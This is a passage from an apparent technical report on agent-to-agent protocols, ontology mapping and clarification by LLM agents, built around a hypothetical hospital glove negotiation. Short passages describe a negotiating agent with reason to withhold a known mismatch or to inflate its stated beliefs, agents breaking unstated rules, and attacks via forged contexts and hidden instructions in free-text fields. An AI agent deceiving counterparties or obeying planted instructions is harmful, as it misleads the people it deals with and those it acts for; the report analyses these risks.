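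Eon found two gaps in A2A. The first is that A2A has no standard place to identify the person asking a question. Eon needs this because its definition of an "active customer" can differ by team and region, so the right answer depends on who is asking. Its engineers put the person's identity in the field that identifies the conversation, which worked because they controlled both ends of the exchange. A hospital group and its supplier would each control only one. The second gap is that answers arrived with too little information about their origin for a second person to check them, so the engineers wrote an extension. They would still choose A2A again because a customer can connect an outside agent to Eon's system without Eon writing new code.

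Vodafone and Google Cloud demonstrated A2A and MCP in an exchange between two organisations' agents at the 2025 conference of TM Forum, a telecoms industry association. Vodafone has an assistant for the staff who plan its computer systems. When a planner's question touches on industry standards, Vodafone's assistant consults TM Forum's, which passes the question to specialised agents and returns advice, for example on which standard programming interfaces to use. A2A carries the conversation between the organisations, and MCP gives the agents access to tools. The project also kept audit trails and detected failures as they happened. Lester Thomas of Vodafone, who gave the demonstration, expects such exchanges between companies' agents to "become normal".

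The demonstration shows that two organisations can connect agents they built separately, but it is weak evidence about bargaining. TM Forum wants its members to follow its standards and Vodafone wants to follow them correctly, so neither agent had a price to negotiate or a reason to withhold information.

### The glove purchase, message by message

Suppose the hospital group's agent and the manufacturer's agent use A2A to negotiate. The manufacturer's first offer, 46 euros, scores 0.40 under the group's mandate. The group's agent may accept an offer on its own only if the offer scores at least 0.45, so it makes a counteroffer.

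| Step | What happens | What A2A software can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The group's agent fetches the manufacturer's card | Signature, protocol version, login method | Whether the key's owner is a reliable glove manufacturer |
| 2 | The group's agent requests a quote for 1,000 cases of sterile EN 455 gloves, and the manufacturer's agent opens a task | Login, message format | How many boxes make up a case |
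| 3 | The manufacturer's agent offers 46 euros, delivery in 10 days and payment after 30, and sets the task to "input required" | Format, task identifier | Whether the offer is firm, and for how long |
| 4 | The group's agent replies with 40 euros on the same terms | Login, format, whether the task is still open | Whether the group can still go back and take the 46 euros |
| 5 | The manufacturer's agent offers 42 euros and again sets "input required" | Format, task identifier | Whether 42 euros is within its mandate |
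| 6 | The group's agent accepts, and the manufacturer's agent sends an order confirmation and sets the task to "completed" | Login, format, whether the task was still open when the acceptance arrived | Whether the agents had authority to commit their principals |

The manufacturer's agent would have used the same "input required" state if it had only been asking which glove sizes the group wanted, rather than making an offer. In FIPA-ACL, steps 3, 4 and 5 would be labelled propose and step 6 accept-proposal. An A2A message has a label for the sender's role but not for the message's purpose. If the group's agent had answered step 5 with "42 euros sounds workable", the manufacturer's agent might have treated that as an acceptance and booked the order.

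The agents can reduce this risk by sending offers as structured data, with separate fields for price, delivery and payment. Their software can then read the number 42 exactly. But A2A does not define the fields, so the companies still have to agree that "price" means euros per case, before tax and including transport.

Structured data would not reveal the mix-up over cases either. If a case holds ten boxes, the hospital group has bought 10,000 boxes at 4.20 euros each, but if it holds twenty, the group has bought 20,000 at 2.10 euros each. Every message in the table passes the protocol's checks either way. An offer of 51 euros from the group's agent would also pass, because the software that runs A2A has no access to the group's limit.

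Even "completed" is ambiguous, because the manufacturer's agent might set this status when it confirms the order or ten days later, when the gloves arrive. Hospital stockroom staff who assume it means delivery could start looking for gloves that are still in a factory.

### Finding and recognising a stranger

In step 1, the group's agent already knew the manufacturer's web address. An agent looking for a new supplier has no standard A2A registry to search, so companies must build a catalogue or rely on someone else's. The Linux Foundation has taken on another project, the Agent Name Service, to help agents find each other and verify each other's identity.

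The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project, has a built-in way to identify agents. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a name that leads to a document containing the agent's public keys. The document is usually hosted on a web domain that the agent's owner controls. The manufacturer's agent signs its requests, and the hospital group checks the signatures against those keys, so the two companies don't need accounts with a common login provider.

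ANP agents describe themselves in linked data, a format in which terms can point to published definitions. A glove listing could link "price" to an entry in a public vocabulary, and the group's agent could follow the link to see what the manufacturer meant. Yuan and colleagues note that the descriptions also specify each action's inputs and outputs and when a person must authorise it. LMOS also uses decentralised identifiers and linked data, and it adapts a format that web engineers designed to describe connected devices. It began at Deutsche Telekom and is now a project of the Eclipse Foundation, another open-source organisation.

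Linking a term to a public vocabulary helps only if the vocabulary defines the term precisely enough. If it defines a case as "a container holding several boxes", both agents can cite that definition and still disagree about how many boxes were ordered.

*Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more centralised arrangement for agents under different administrations. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Each administration runs gateways and a management centre. An agent registers with its local gateway, the management centre issues its credentials, and the gateway gives it an identity code and records what it can do. Gateways exchange digests, which are short summaries of the kinds of service behind each gateway, rather than the full records.

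If the hospital group's agent were buying gloves, it would send a request to its own gateway. That gateway would search its directory and, if it found nothing, forward the request to another gateway, and so on until one found a match. The answer would return along the same path, and the two agents would then talk to each other directly. The draft's diagram shows A2A on that direct link, so the gateways would supplement A2A.

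The digests keep suppliers' details private, but the buyer gets less protection. Its request may pass through several gateways, whose operators could learn that a hospital group is short of gloves before the bargaining begins. The draft also makes discovery across administrations optional and allows it only between those that have agreed to trust each other. The draft was due to expire on 30 August 2026 and was not a formal standard.

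These schemes can all help identify an agent's organisation, but none of their identifiers alone shows that the agent is allowed to spend 42,000 euros of its principal's money.

### How much a protocol should standardise

Yuan and colleagues offer a single explanation for these gaps. Their April 2026 survey rates 18 protocols on nine features in three layers. The communication layer delivers messages securely, the syntactic layer gives them a shared structure, and the semantic layer helps agents interpret them the same way. Thirteen of the 18 protocols earn full marks for transport, and twelve do for defining message formats. Few do as well on the semantic features: clarifying ambiguous requests, keeping track of shared context, and verifying that a plan or result matches what the other side intended.

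The survey also describes task management as increasingly mature, but its table gives full marks to only six protocols and partial marks to ten. The researchers based these ratings mainly on official specifications, not on tests of working systems, and call them interpretive.

A2A is one of the exceptions. The survey gives it full marks for clarification and context and a partial mark for verification, but also says that A2A does not specify how agents should negotiate meaning when a request is ambiguous. Both judgements are defensible because A2A, unlike many protocols, lets the manufacturer's agent pause a task and ask a question, but the agent must first notice the ambiguity. In the glove purchase, neither agent notices that "case" is ambiguous, so the manufacturer's agent does not ask what it means.

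One view is that a protocol should have few rules. FIPA-ACL tried to standardise what messages mean, and few companies adopted it. Language models can also interpret much unfamiliar wording without a formal standard. Each extra rule is another thing that can break, and Ghumare notes that version 1.0 of A2A broke every program written to read the previous version's messages. A company may also prefer to keep its bargaining methods out of a public specification.

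A minimal protocol can still allow additions. An A2A card can list extensions, and a client must follow the rules of any marked as required. Hospitals and glove manufacturers could agree on an extension with labels for offers and acceptances and a field for the number of boxes in a case, and a bank using A2A for something else would not need to support it.

The opposing view is that somebody has to define what messages mean, and that leaving this to each pair of companies recreates the problem A2A was meant to solve. Yuan and colleagues argue that when a protocol doesn't define meaning, developers put the missing rules into prompts and custom software, which are hard to maintain and hard for a partner to reuse. Luca Muscariello, an engineer at the network equipment maker Cisco, supports A2A but calls it "the syntactic layer". In the Linux Foundation's April announcement, he says there is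 an enormous opportunity to build "richer semantics and interaction models" on top of it. Some projects have started doing this. Agents using the Agora protocol can work out a format in plain language and save it for later exchanges, and researchers have tried automatic checks on offers sent over A2A.

A common standard is easier to justify for the form of a deal than for the meaning of its terms. Buyers of gloves, steel and advertising space all need to know whether a message is an offer, when the offer expires and which offer an acceptance refers to. A few standard labels would cover these needs, and FIPA had most of them by 2002. The number of boxes in a case matters only to people who trade goods packed that way, and they are better placed to define it than the engineers who maintain A2A.

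## Semantic mismatch, shared ontologies and translation between them

A2A leaves it to the hospital group and the manufacturer to define a "case". If they don't, the result may be a semantic mismatch, in which two agents attach different meanings to the same term or leave different things unstated.

### Four ways to agree only on the words

Units cause the simplest mismatches. If the manufacturer promises delivery "in 10 days" and counts working days, the gloves arrive after 14 days, four days later than the hospital group expected. Currencies, weights and pack sizes cause the same problem.

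Two agents may also draw the boundaries of a concept differently. Suppose the group has stopped buying latex because of allergies, so "surgical glove" in its purchasing system covers only synthetic gloves. The manufacturer's catalogue lists latex and synthetic gloves under one heading. A contract for "1,000 cases of sterile surgical gloves meeting EN 455" would then let the manufacturer ship latex gloves that the group cannot use.

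Other mismatches come from what nobody mentions. Suppose the agents agree on 40 euros a case without discussing transport. The manufacturer normally charges for transport separately, but the group's buyers normally expect the price to include it. If transport costs 3 euros a case, the two companies will disagree about who owes 3,000 euros.

Agents can also differ over what counts as a commitment. To get a better price, the group's agent writes, "We will need 4,000 cases next year." It means this as a forecast, but the manufacturer's agent records a minimum purchase and lowers its price. A dispute starts when the group orders only 2,500.

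### A case of 10 boxes and a case of 8

Suppose the hospital group's purchasing system counts 10 boxes to a case and the manufacturer's catalogue counts 8. The group's limit of 50 euros a case then means 5 euros a box, while the manufacturer's limit of 30 euros applies to a case of 8. Delivery takes 10 days and payment is due after 90 days, as the group's limit assumes.

The agents agree on 40 euros a case, which looks like an even split of the range from 30 to 50. But 8 boxes are worth only 40 euros to the group, so it gains nothing, while the manufacturer gains 10 euros a case, or 10,000 euros on the order. The true bargaining range for an 8-box case was 30 to 40 euros, so an even split would have been 35.

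The group also receives 8,000 boxes instead of 10,000. If it buys the other 2,000 elsewhere at 5 euros each, it will have spent 50,000 euros, the most it was willing to pay for all 10,000. At 42 euros a case, it would have lost 2 euros per case.

The group's safeguards do not catch the error because they rely on the group's own definition. Its agent gives the offer a score of 0.75, above the 0.45 at which it may accept without asking. The correct conversion of 40 euros for 8 boxes is 50 euros for 10, which reduces the score to 0.25, the lowest the mandate allows. The agent would then have sent the offer to the purchasing manager.

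Which side loses depends on whose definition prevails. If the group could insist on 10 boxes for 40 euros, it would keep its gain of 10 euros a case. The manufacturer's gain would shrink to 2.50 euros, because its minimum price for 10 boxes is 37.50 euros. A manufacturer's agent that noticed the two definitions differed would therefore have a reason not to mention it.

### Ontologies and trade vocabularies

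The two companies could expose the difference before the bargaining starts by writing their definitions in a form that software can compare. An ontology does this. Laera, Blacoe and colleagues, in *Argumentation over Ontology Correspondences in MAS* (2007), divide an ontology into five parts:

| Part | Fragment for the glove order |
|---|---|
| Concepts | Glove, box, case, offer |
| Concept hierarchy | A sterile surgical glove is a kind of surgical glove, which is a kind of medical glove |
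| Properties | A case *contains* boxes; an offer *has a price* |
| Property hierarchy | *Has a price before tax* is a kind of *has a price* |
| Individuals | Offer 17, for 1,000 cases at 40 euros |

A program can infer from the hierarchy that sterile surgical gloves would satisfy a request for medical gloves, but not the reverse. OWL, the standard web language for ontologies, can also restrict a concept, for example by stating that every case contains exactly 10 boxes.

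Companies can take some of this from existing standards. GS1, the organisation behind retail barcodes, requires a separate product number for each pack size, such as an 8-box case and a 10-box case. An order that includes the number leaves no doubt about how many boxes the group is buying. The International Chamber of Commerce publishes delivery terms called Incoterms, which specify who pays for transport. Under "Ex Works" the buyer collects the goods, and under "Delivered Duty Paid" the seller pays for transport and import duty.

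Some standard codes are too coarse to help. For example, the United Nations package-type code for a case does not specify how much is inside.

Trade also has several competing vocabularies. UNSPSC, a classification that began at the United Nations, sorts products and services into categories, as do GS1's GPC and the industrial standards ECLASS and ETIM. A hospital group that uses UNSPSC and a manufacturer that uses GPC must translate between the two. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes a reference mapping between UNSPSC and GPC with 19,620 links. Only 255, about 1.3 per cent, join categories with the same meaning. In 17,738 the categories merely overlap, and in the rest one category contains the other.

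### Building a semantic bridge

A semantic bridge is a rule that translates a term from one party's ontology into a term from the other's. For the gloves, it would multiply the manufacturer's number of cases by 8 to get boxes, and divide the price per case by 8. The group's agent would then see an offer of 5 euros a box, which is its limit.

*MAFRA* (Maedche, Motik and colleagues, 2002) is an early framework for building such rules. The software first puts both ontologies into the same format, splits compound names into words and expands abbreviations. It then scores how similar each pair of concepts is. One score compares their names using WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and another compares their properties. Further steps raise a pair's score if the concepts above or below them in the hierarchies match.

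In the next stage, the software picks pairs to connect and attaches a conversion to each. It can then run the conversions on records such as offers. Maedche and colleagues left much of the conversion stage to human experts, especially deciding when a conversion applies.

Their example shows why those conditions need care. One ontology describes members of royal families as individuals with a recorded sex, while the other has only the concepts "man" and "woman". The bridge classifies an individual as a woman if the record contains an "F" and as a man otherwise, so it would classify a queen whose sex was left blank as a man. A glove bridge that treated every unlabelled pack as a 10-box case would fail in the same way.

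Name comparison can also go wrong, since it would give a perfect score to the false match between the two companies' "case". In a 2025 test on ontologies about reusing and recycling materials, all four systems that Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues evaluated produced false matches between names that shared a word. For one system, Matcha, every mapping with the highest confidence was wrong. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a correct match unless someone has checked that the system's scores track its accuracy.

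Automatic reasoning catches some of these errors. If the group's ontology states that a case contains exactly 10 boxes, the manufacturer's states exactly 8, and a mapping treats the two concepts as identical, then no object can be a case, and software can detect the contradiction. Real mappings produce many such contradictions. In tests on ontologies about organising conferences, OAEI (2025) found that some mappings made it impossible for any paper to be a "rejected paper", while others created dubious new relations, for example between "sponsorship" and "registration fee". But software can't detect the mismatch in case sizes if either company's ontology omits the number of boxes.

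Many useful mappings between ontologies also involve more than a pair of matching terms. For example, "accepted paper" in one ontology may correspond to "paper with the decision *accepted*" in another, and converting 8-box cases into 10-box cases requires arithmetic. Matcha was the only system entered in the 2025 test of complex mappings between conference ontologies, and none of its complex mappings was correct.

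### How well language models match ontologies

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching systems on common tests since 2004. Precision is the share of a system's mappings that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct mappings it finds. The usual summary score, F1, is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high.

*GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2025) uses a language model to write a definition of each concept before matching ontologies, so the system can compare more than names. On biomedical ontologies, it often did as well as established systems. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025) instead uses the model in place of a human expert, and consults it only about the mappings that a conventional matcher leaves uncertain.

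LogMapLLM, which works in this second way, and Agent-OM, which relies more heavily on language models, both entered the 2025 OAEI tests. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes one version of Agent-OM that uses commercial models and a cheaper one that uses open-source models. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. LogMap is the conventional matcher underlying LogMapLLM, and a dash means the system did not take part.

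| Test | Agent-OM | LogMapLLM | LogMap | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and mouse anatomy | 92 | 90 | 88 | Matcha, 94 |
| Tumour terms | 21 | 78 | 74 | LogMapLLM, 78 |
| Conference organisation | 61 | – | 64 | ALIN, 65 |
| Reuse and recycling | 60 | – | 65 | LogMap, 65 |
| Archaeology in several languages | 33 | – | 24 | Agent-OM, 33 |
| Product classifications | – | – | 6 | MDMapper, 9 |

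On the anatomy test, the language model raised LogMap's precision from 92 to 96 per cent, mostly by removing false matches, and barely changed its recall. The run took 500 seconds instead of 8, which hardly matters if a company prepares its mappings before a negotiation. The test is fairly easy, since a program that matches only identical names scores 77.

Agent-OM did best where the names were in different languages, and it was the first system to find any mappings between French and Italian terms. Its results on tumour terms were poor. On the conference test it gave every mapping full confidence, so a buyer's software could not have used the confidence scores to decide which mappings a person should check.

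A model that stands in for an expert also has to make few mistakes. The OAEI organisers simulated experts who answered some questions wrongly. Compared with having no expert, both participating systems did better on the conference test when the expert was wrong 10 per cent of the time, but worse when it was wrong 20 per cent.

The systems did worst on the product classifications, which matter most for purchasing. MDMapper's average of 9 per cent comes almost entirely from one pair, ETIM and ECLASS, on which it scored 44 per cent. About two-thirds of the links in that pair are exact equivalents. On the other four pairs, including GPC and UNSPSC, no system reached 1 per cent. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues attribute these low scores to the scarcity of exact equivalents, which the systems are best at finding. They also tried a measure that gives credit for partly correct relations, but the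 best score on ECLASS and GPC was still only about 6 per cent.

Neither Agent-OM nor LogMapLLM was run on the product test, so those figures don't show how well a language model would do. LogMapLLM also used Gemini 2.5, which is well behind the models of late 2026, and a current model given both catalogues would probably do much better. OAEI (2026) again plans a test of relations other than equivalence for this year's campaign. A buyer that wants to rely on a current model can test it sooner, on a few hundred products whose correct mapping its staff already know.

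### Bargaining over the translation

These tests assume that one program can read both ontologies and that a correct answer exists. In a negotiation, the two sides may prefer different answers. The manufacturer would like its latex gloves to count as what the group calls "surgical gloves" so that it can offer them, while the group would prefer a narrower mapping. Laera, Tamma and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Arguing over ontology alignments* that agents with different interests may accept different mappings between the same two ontologies.

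*An approach to ontology mapping negotiation* (Silva, Maio and Rocha, 2005) proposed one of the first procedures for settling such differences. Each agent sorts its possible bridges into five classes by its confidence in them. It discards the weakest class and leaves the next to its user. Bridges in the middle class are negotiable, so the agent will not propose them but may accept them if the other agent proposes them. It proposes those in the fourth class and treats the strongest as mandatory.

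The agents discuss the mandatory bridges first. If either agent refuses one, the talks end without agreement. They then exchange proposals for the other bridges. If one agent proposes a bridge that the other considers negotiable, the second agent looks for a justification to raise its confidence and records how much it had to concede. At the end, each agent adds up its confidence in the bridges it accepted this way and subtracts its total concessions. If the result is poor, it can ask to revise the mapping.

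Silva and colleagues assumed that both agents are honest and do not bluff. Without that assumption, the manufacturer's agent could declare the latex bridge mandatory and force the group to accept it or leave. They reported no test results and warned that the simplest measure of stretch is so small that the final balance would always be positive.

Laera and colleagues let the agents argue for or against a mapping between two concepts. An argument may rest on the concepts' names, internal structure, neighbours in the hierarchy, known examples or formal meaning. Each agent privately ranks these kinds of argument, and it rejects an objection if it ranks the kind of argument under attack above the kind the objection uses.

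In the worked example, a repository of candidate mappings links "paper author" in one ontology to both "author" and "paper" in the other, with a confidence of 0.45 for "author" and 0.54 for "paper", the wrong match. The first agent relies on names and accepts both links. The second relies on structure and objects to the link to "paper" because no concept above or beside "paper author" in the hierarchy matches any concept above or beside "paper". The agents keep only the link to "author". A mapping counts as agreed if its supporting arguments belong to every position that each agent could consistently defend, and as agreeable if they belong to at least one such position for each agent.

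In most tests, the agents' F1 was higher after arguing than before. On four real bibliographic ontologies, the method matched or beat two established tools. But in two tests F1 fell to zero because the agents had ranked the kinds of argument in opposite order and could not agree on many of the mappings. Companies with opposing interests could easily end up in the same position. The agent that wants a service must also ask for the other agent's ontology, which a supplier may not want to hand over.

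In *Negotiating over Ontological Correspondences with Asymmetric and Incomplete Knowledge* (2014), Payne and Tamma argued that an ontology may contain commercially sensitive knowledge, which a self-interested agent could exploit in later deals. In their procedure, each agent keeps its ontology private and holds a private list of possible mappings, each with a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The agents take turns revealing a mapping, strongest first, and average their beliefs about it. They drop any mapping whose average falls below a threshold.

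Suppose the manufacturer sells 10-box cartons as well as 8-box cases. The negotiation might go as follows, with the opening figures taken from Payne and Tamma's example. The group's agent proposes that its "case" is the manufacturer's "case", with a belief of 0.9. The manufacturer's agent doesn't have this mapping on its list, which counts as zero, so the average is 0.45. It objects that the group's "case" matches its "carton", with a belief of 0.8. The group's agent gives that mapping a belief of 0.5, so the average is 0.65 and the agents prefer it to the first mapping.

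The fixed order limits how much each side reveals. Once the manufacturer's agent has proposed a mapping at 0.3, the group's agent can infer that none of the other side's unrevealed mappings scores higher. If the threshold is 0.45, the group's agent need not propose any new mapping in which its own belief is below 0.6, because the average of the two beliefs could not reach the threshold.

Payne and Tamma tested this on 21 pairs of conference ontologies, giving each agent the output of eight existing matchers. On average, an agent disclosed only 16.76 per cent of its mappings. The results were typically within about 5 per cent of the best possible under complete information, as measured by the agents' own beliefs.

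With a low threshold, the agents reached 61 per cent precision and 68 per cent recall. With a high one, they reached 91 per cent precision and 48 per cent recall. A matcher picked at random averaged 64 per cent precision and 56 per cent recall. A high threshold is probably better for a buyer, because a false mapping can lead to a bad contract, while a missing one leads to a question.

The agents in this experiment had no reason to lie, but a manufacturer whose belief in the latex mapping was only 0.2 could claim 1.0 and raise the average by 0.4. Because the agents keep their ontologies secret, each can test the agreed mapping only against its own, so both can miss a contradiction between the ontologies, such as the two definitions of "case". The procedure also handles only exact equivalents, which leaves out most of the links between GPC and UNSPSC.

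Both agents also start with lists of mappings made elsewhere. Santos, Payne and colleagues, in *Discovering Ontological Correspondences through Dialogue*, worked on agents that find the mappings themselves as they talk, while exposing only part of their ontologies. For the gloves, only a small part is worth exposing. The number of boxes in a case isn't secret, and the manufacturer can state it without revealing its costs.

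### Are shared ontologies worth the cost?

The history of the field gives reason to doubt that agents can rely on a shared ontology. Yuan and colleagues point to FIPA-ACL, which has a field for naming an ontology, and to later attempts to describe web services in formal terms, which few companies adopted because they were brittle and took too much engineering. Laera and colleagues consider a single universal ontology impractical, partly because nobody can foresee what future agents will need. The alternative is to translate between ontologies, but Maedche and colleagues judged that mapping two ontologies is as hard as building one, since somebody has to understand both.

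However, separate translations for every pair of organisations soon take more work than a shared vocabulary. Twenty hospital groups and thirty manufacturers form 600 pairs. If each direction needs its own mapping, as Silva and colleagues assume, that makes 1,200 mappings. If all fifty organisations translate to and from one shared vocabulary, they need only 100.

Maintaining a bridge is the harder part. If the manufacturer switches to 6-box cases, a bridge that still multiplies by 8 will produce wrong quantities without warning. GS1's numbers help because the new pack size needs a new number, which the old bridge will not recognise. Language models can reduce the work by drafting mappings and flagging catalogue changes, though the 2025 results suggest that someone should check the mappings that affect the price.

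Cost is a strong argument against an ontology of everything a hospital buys, but a much weaker one against a short list of the terms that decide what a deal is worth. For gloves, that list might include the product number, boxes per case, material, transport, tax, whether delivery dates count calendar or working days, and whether a quantity is a forecast or a promise. The misunderstanding over cases cost the hospital group 5,000 euros on a single order compared with an even split at 35 euros, and recording the number of boxes per case would have taken one field. Two agents with no shared list can still agree on a few such fields at the start of a session.

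## How agents settle meanings during the conversation

Agents built on language models can also settle a meaning by asking about it. The hospital group's agent could ask, "How many boxes are in one of your cases?", and the manufacturer's agent could answer, "Eight." The group's agent could then score the manufacturer's offer correctly without anyone having mapped one ontology to another beforehand.

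Older agents could do little to settle meanings during a conversation. An agent using FIPA-ACL could reply that it had not understood a message, but it could ask only the questions its programmers had foreseen. A language model can ask about almost any term and interpret an answer written in ordinary sentences, even from a supplier the group has never dealt with.

### What asking costs

Every question takes one model call to write and another to answer. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) puts the average cost of a natural-language exchange between two agents at 2 US cents. That is negligible for a glove order worth 40,000 euros, but it adds up for agents that exchange thousands of routine messages a day.

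An agent's answers to the same question also vary. The manufacturer's agent might say "eight" on Monday and "it depends on the product" on Tuesday. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for 48 computer tasks and ran each version three times. Agents using DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model with the best average score, succeeded at least once in 40 per cent of cases but all three times in only 11 per cent.

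*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) argues that people survive constant misunderstandings because they correct them almost automatically and with little effort, and that a misunderstanding does most harm when neither side notices it. If the group's agent wrongly assumes ten boxes to a case and never mentions the number, the manufacturer's agent cannot correct the mistake.

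### How often agents ask

Models can often recognise that a question is ambiguous but answer it without asking for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models identified a majority of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each one was ambiguous, though they also flagged many clear ones. Yet the models nearly always answered the questions when asked them directly. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5 per cent of ambiguous questions, and less often when they had relevant passages to read.

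Those models are now old, but newer ones still ask for clarification too rarely. Huang and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four different harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools). The agents asked for clarification in about 10% of runs in three of the harnesses and about 25% in the fourth. A company can therefore change how often its agent asks by changing the harness and keeping the same model.

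With complete instructions, the agents finished 77 per cent of tasks, but without a clear statement of the goal they finished only 14 per cent. When a rule was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, they again finished 77 per cent, but broke the rule every time. This is partly due to the test's design, since an agent can follow an unstated rule only by luck or by asking, but the agents seldom asked. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received full instructions, success would have risen from 12 to 37 per cent where the goal was missing, and from zero to 3 per cent where a rule was missing.

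As with the missing rule, nothing prompts the agent to ask how many boxes are in a case, because an order for "1,000 cases at 40 euros" looks complete without that number.

Agents that do ask may ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question typically came about halfway through the work. By then, the agents in the glove negotiation might have exchanged several offers based on different cases.

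An early misreading can also be hard to correct. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 discussions in which groups of agents reached a wrong answer. The agents persisted with a wrong framing of the problem in 60 per cent of failed discussions, compared with 8 per cent of successful ones. Agents interpreted something differently from each other in only 98 of the failures, about 3 per cent. That figure probably understates the risk between companies, because these agents had all read the same question and wanted the same thing.

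In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) argue that telling an agent to ask when in doubt is not enough. In their experiments, models prompted this way either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training a model with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other on whether the query needed a question.

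### A layer for meaning

Another remedy is to give the agent a list of what it must know before it acts. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such lists into the exchange. It would add a semantic layer above protocols such as A2A to fix the meaning of a message's contents before the main task starts. The group, most of whom work at Cisco, includes Luca Muscariello, who called A2A "the syntactic layer".

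Their example is a request for a flight from Los Angeles to New York next Tuesday. Under A2A, the booking agent can guess which New York airport the traveller means, start an open-ended discussion or refuse the request. The semantic layer replaces this choice with a fixed procedure.

The process begins with a handshake, in which the first agent's software sends a hello message listing the shared contexts it supports. A shared context is a named, versioned, machine-readable definition of the concepts, tasks and fields in one area of business. The other agent's software selects a context from the list and gives the location of its official definition. The first agent's software then locks the choice, and both sides use that context for the rest of the session. FIPA-ACL messages could specify an ontology, but agents had no procedure in FIPA-ACL for choosing one together.

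The next step, grounding, ties each value in the request to a field in the context. "Los Angeles" becomes the airport code LAX and "next Tuesday" becomes a date. "New York" fits three airports, so the software leaves the destination field open and sends a query that names the field and the ambiguous value. The other side returns the three codes as options. The software sends a query for each unresolved field, rather than leaving that choice to the model.

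Finally, the receiving side checks every message against the locked context. If a message contains an undefined concept, the software can reject it or start another round of clarification. Both sides can save a newly agreed definition for later sessions.

### The word "case" under a locked context

Suppose an association of medical suppliers has published a shared context for glove orders, and both agents support it. The group's agent wants "1,000 cases of surgical gloves in 10 days". Grounding might go as follows.

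| Field in the context | What the group's request contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1,000 | The software fills in the field |
| Boxes per case | Nothing | Query; the manufacturer's side returns "8" |
| Material | "Surgical gloves" | Query; the options are latex and synthetic |
| Delivery time | "10 days" | Query; the options are calendar and working days |
| Transport | Nothing | Query; the options are included and charged separately |

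Once the group's agent knows that a case holds 8 boxes, it can lower its limit to 40 euros a case. If the group still needs 10,000 boxes, it must order 1,250 cases. The agents then start bargaining over the same product.

The procedure depends on the context having the right fields. If the association forgot to include "boxes per case", every message would pass validation and the two companies would still disagree. Grounding can also hide the disagreement. If the group's software takes the figure 10 from its own purchasing records, it marks the field as resolved and sends no query. The order then at least states the figure openly, but someone at the manufacturer has to compare it with the catalogue.

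### Open problems with a shared context

The 2025 paper supports this design with worked examples and lists a prototype of the semantic layer among the next steps. These examples cannot show how many misunderstandings the layer would prevent, or whether it would do much better than an agent that just asks for clarification. A query about a named field has a fixed form, whereas open-ended clarification, Fleming and colleagues argue, is expensive because every turn takes another model call, and unpredictable because the same exchange can end differently each time.

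The handshake takes time too. The researchers expect it to be worthwhile when agents keep one session open for many messages, perhaps thousands. That suits regular trading partners better than a hospital group buying once from a new supplier.

Some terms are also hard to define with a fixed list of values. For a request such as "a stylish hotel", the researchers suggest comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The comparison works only if both agents use the same embedding model, and aligning different models is still an open research problem.

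The procedure also relies on the other side's answers. In the flight example, the booking agent's software returns all three airport codes at once. A real manufacturer's agent may not know the answer, may misread the query or may prefer not to reply.

A locked context also gives attackers new targets. Fleming and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a false version of a payments context with the sender and recipient swapped. An attacker could also remove the newest version from the hello message, so that the agents fall back on an older one with a known ambiguity. The researchers propose that recognised authorities sign the contexts, much as certificate authorities vouch for websites. Signatures do not help against instructions hidden in a free-text field, which can pass validation and still mislead the receiving model. The researchers consider that problem unsolved. They also expect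 that writing the contexts will take cooperation across whole industries.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) instead tests terms by how agents use them. Both agents respond to the same events, and the protocol certifies only the terms on which their responses rarely differ. The agents then use only certified terms for messages with serious consequences. In the glove purchase, both agents could say which of the same twenty products are surgical gloves. If only the manufacturer's agent included the latex ones, their answers would reveal the difference even though neither agent had thought to ask about latex.

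### Agora

Two companies that trade every week should not have to settle the same meanings each time. Agora, a protocol that Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets agents start in natural language and standardise only the exchanges that recur. The agents record the format and meaning of such an exchange in a protocol document, a plain-text description that other agents can also use.

Agora identifies each document by its hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so neither side can alter a definition and keep the old hash. A message carries its contents, the hash and a list of places where the receiver can download the document. If the receiver already has a program for that document, it runs the program without calling a language model. Otherwise its model reads the document and answers, and can write a program once such requests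 become frequent. If the program fails, the agents return to natural language.

Marro and colleagues first demonstrated this with two agents, one that took bookings for guided tours in London and one that provided weather forecasts. After a few rounds of negotiation, the agents agreed that a request would contain a place and a date. The reply would give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Negotiating the document and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents, which the savings had covered by the third forecast.

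The researchers then built a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants requested services such as taxis, hotel rooms and restaurant meals from the other 15 agents. Handling 1,000 requests cost 7.67 dollars with Agora and 36.23 dollars with natural language alone. The saving grew over time as agents reused one another's documents.

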